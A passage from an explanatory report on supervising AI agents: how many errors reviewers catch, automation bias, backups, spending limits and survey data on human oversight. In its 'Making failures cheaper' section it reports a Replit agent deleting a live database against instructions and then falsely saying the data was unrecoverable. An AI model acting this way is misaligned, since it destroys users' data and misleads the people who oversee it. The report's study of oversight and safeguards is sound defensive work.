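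New information seems to improve a check more than another opinion does. In *Unanimously Wrong*, telling a model to argue against the agreed answer didn't overturn any of 746 unanimous votes. Showing it documents containing evidence against the answer overturned 14 to 27 percent of the wrong ones and only 3 to 6 percent of the right ones. An operator should therefore give an automatic check information the agent didn't use, such as the bank's record of a payment.

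### How many errors human reviewers catch

Human checkers don't share a model's training, but its answer can influence them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

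*EduPanel* (2026), a study of teaching videos, found a similar rate. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors, ranging from 29 percent of the smallest to 55 percent of the largest. They also objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings.

If reviewers catch 44 percent of failures, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would still cause harmful failures on 5.6 percent of tasks. If the agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, human review at that catch rate would not be enough for any task in the earlier table. But rating a video is a matter of judgement, and reviewers may catch far more errors in work with clear right answers.

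As agents improve, false alarms make up a larger share of reviewers' objections. If reviewers behaved as they did in *EduPanel*, about one objection in three would be correct for an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time, but only about one in 24 for an agent that succeeds 99 percent. A reviewer who keeps finding that the agent was right has good reason to stop objecting, and will then miss more of the real errors.

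Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much, and researchers disagree about how common it is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Dratsch's experiment was an exception, because it found the bias in radiologists reading images in their own field.

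The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a long form to reject would probably have the same effect. Explaining the AI's advice may not help people catch its mistakes. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that showing them visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

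An operator can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the agent's real work. This can also shorten testing. Showing a 99.9 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence takes 3,000 tasks without a failure. Completing 300 without a failure shows, with the same confidence, that the agent fails at most 1 percent of the time. If reviewers also catch all of 30 planted errors, they miss at most 10 percent, again with 95 percent confidence. Together, these results show with at least 90 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of tasks end in a failure that reviewers miss. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the agent's real ones, which is difficult to arrange when the agent hasn't yet failed.

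### Making failures cheaper

Some safeguards reduce L, the loss from each failure, without changing how often the agent fails. In July 2025, the Replit agent mentioned earlier was building an application for the software investor Jason Lemkin when it deleted his live database against his instructions. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

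The backup did not change how the agent failed, but it made the loss temporary instead of permanent. Suppose a database change earns $100, losing the data would cost $1 million, and restoring it costs $5,000.

| Backup | Average loss (L) | Break-even success rate | Tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 99.99% | 1 in 10,001 |
| Works 90% of the time | $104,500 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,046 |
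| Works 99% of the time | $14,950 | 99.3% | 1 in 151 |

Even with the better backup, its rare failures account for two-thirds of the average loss. Testing the backup may therefore reduce the risk with less effort than improving the agent. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, or one mistake could delete both copies.

Spending limits work in a similar way. Even with the $200 limit per refund suggested earlier, an agent that misreads a rule could pay out 1,000 wrong refunds before anyone notices. A daily limit of $5,000 would stop it after 25 refunds of $200. Limits on the total matter most for losses that could bankrupt a small firm.

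An operator can require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or emailing a customer. The agent may still propose the wrong action, but the reviewer has a chance to stop it. Lemkin's instructions didn't protect his database because the agent could ignore them. Pan and colleagues recommend writing rules for an agent as one would for a junior employee, then enforcing them through permissions and separate checks that the agent can't override.

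Undoing a mistake takes time, and someone has to notice it first. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent corrupts a rarely used table, the last good copy may be gone before anyone opens the table.

### How closely people supervise agents

Developers of working agents already rely heavily on human oversight. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Melissa Pan, Negar Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in regular or trial use. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five. When asked how they evaluated their agents, 74 percent of those who answered said people checked the output.

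Short runs limit how far an error can spread. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a ten-step run contains an error about 10 percent of the time, and the reviewer has only ten steps to examine.

The teams also limited what their agents could do. Sixteen of the 20 had their agents follow a workflow set out in advance. One team's agent could read a live system and write bug reports, but engineers made any changes themselves. Some teams had a second model rate its confidence in each response, then sent experts the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because such ratings can be a poor guide to which answers are wrong, as the Princeton results on agents' confidence in their own work showed.

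Participants in the 2025 study came largely from the researchers' professional networks. Many of the systems were also chosen for work where delays and mistakes mattered less, so the study doesn't show that the same safeguards would be enough for high-stakes tasks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of nearly one million tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers. It estimates that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

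If that last figure is right, an operator could have people approve every irreversible action by reviewing about eight actions in 1,000, which would give them more time for each one. But a much larger share of long tasks would need a review. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a third of tasks with 50 tool calls would include at least one. The estimates also depend on Anthropic's own model, Claude, which classified each call without seeing the rest of the customer's system. Some of the calls were probably tests with no real effects, and some customers may have reviewed the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

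People were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble. That can work for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it offers little protection against an action that does damage before anyone can interrupt it.

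OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. An operator who leaves an agent alone on such tasks shouldn't expect the success rate that OpenAI's researchers get by intervening.

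Such supervision is getting harder to provide. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. If researchers spent a quarter of their time reviewing, each hour of review would have to cover more than 12 hours of agent work.
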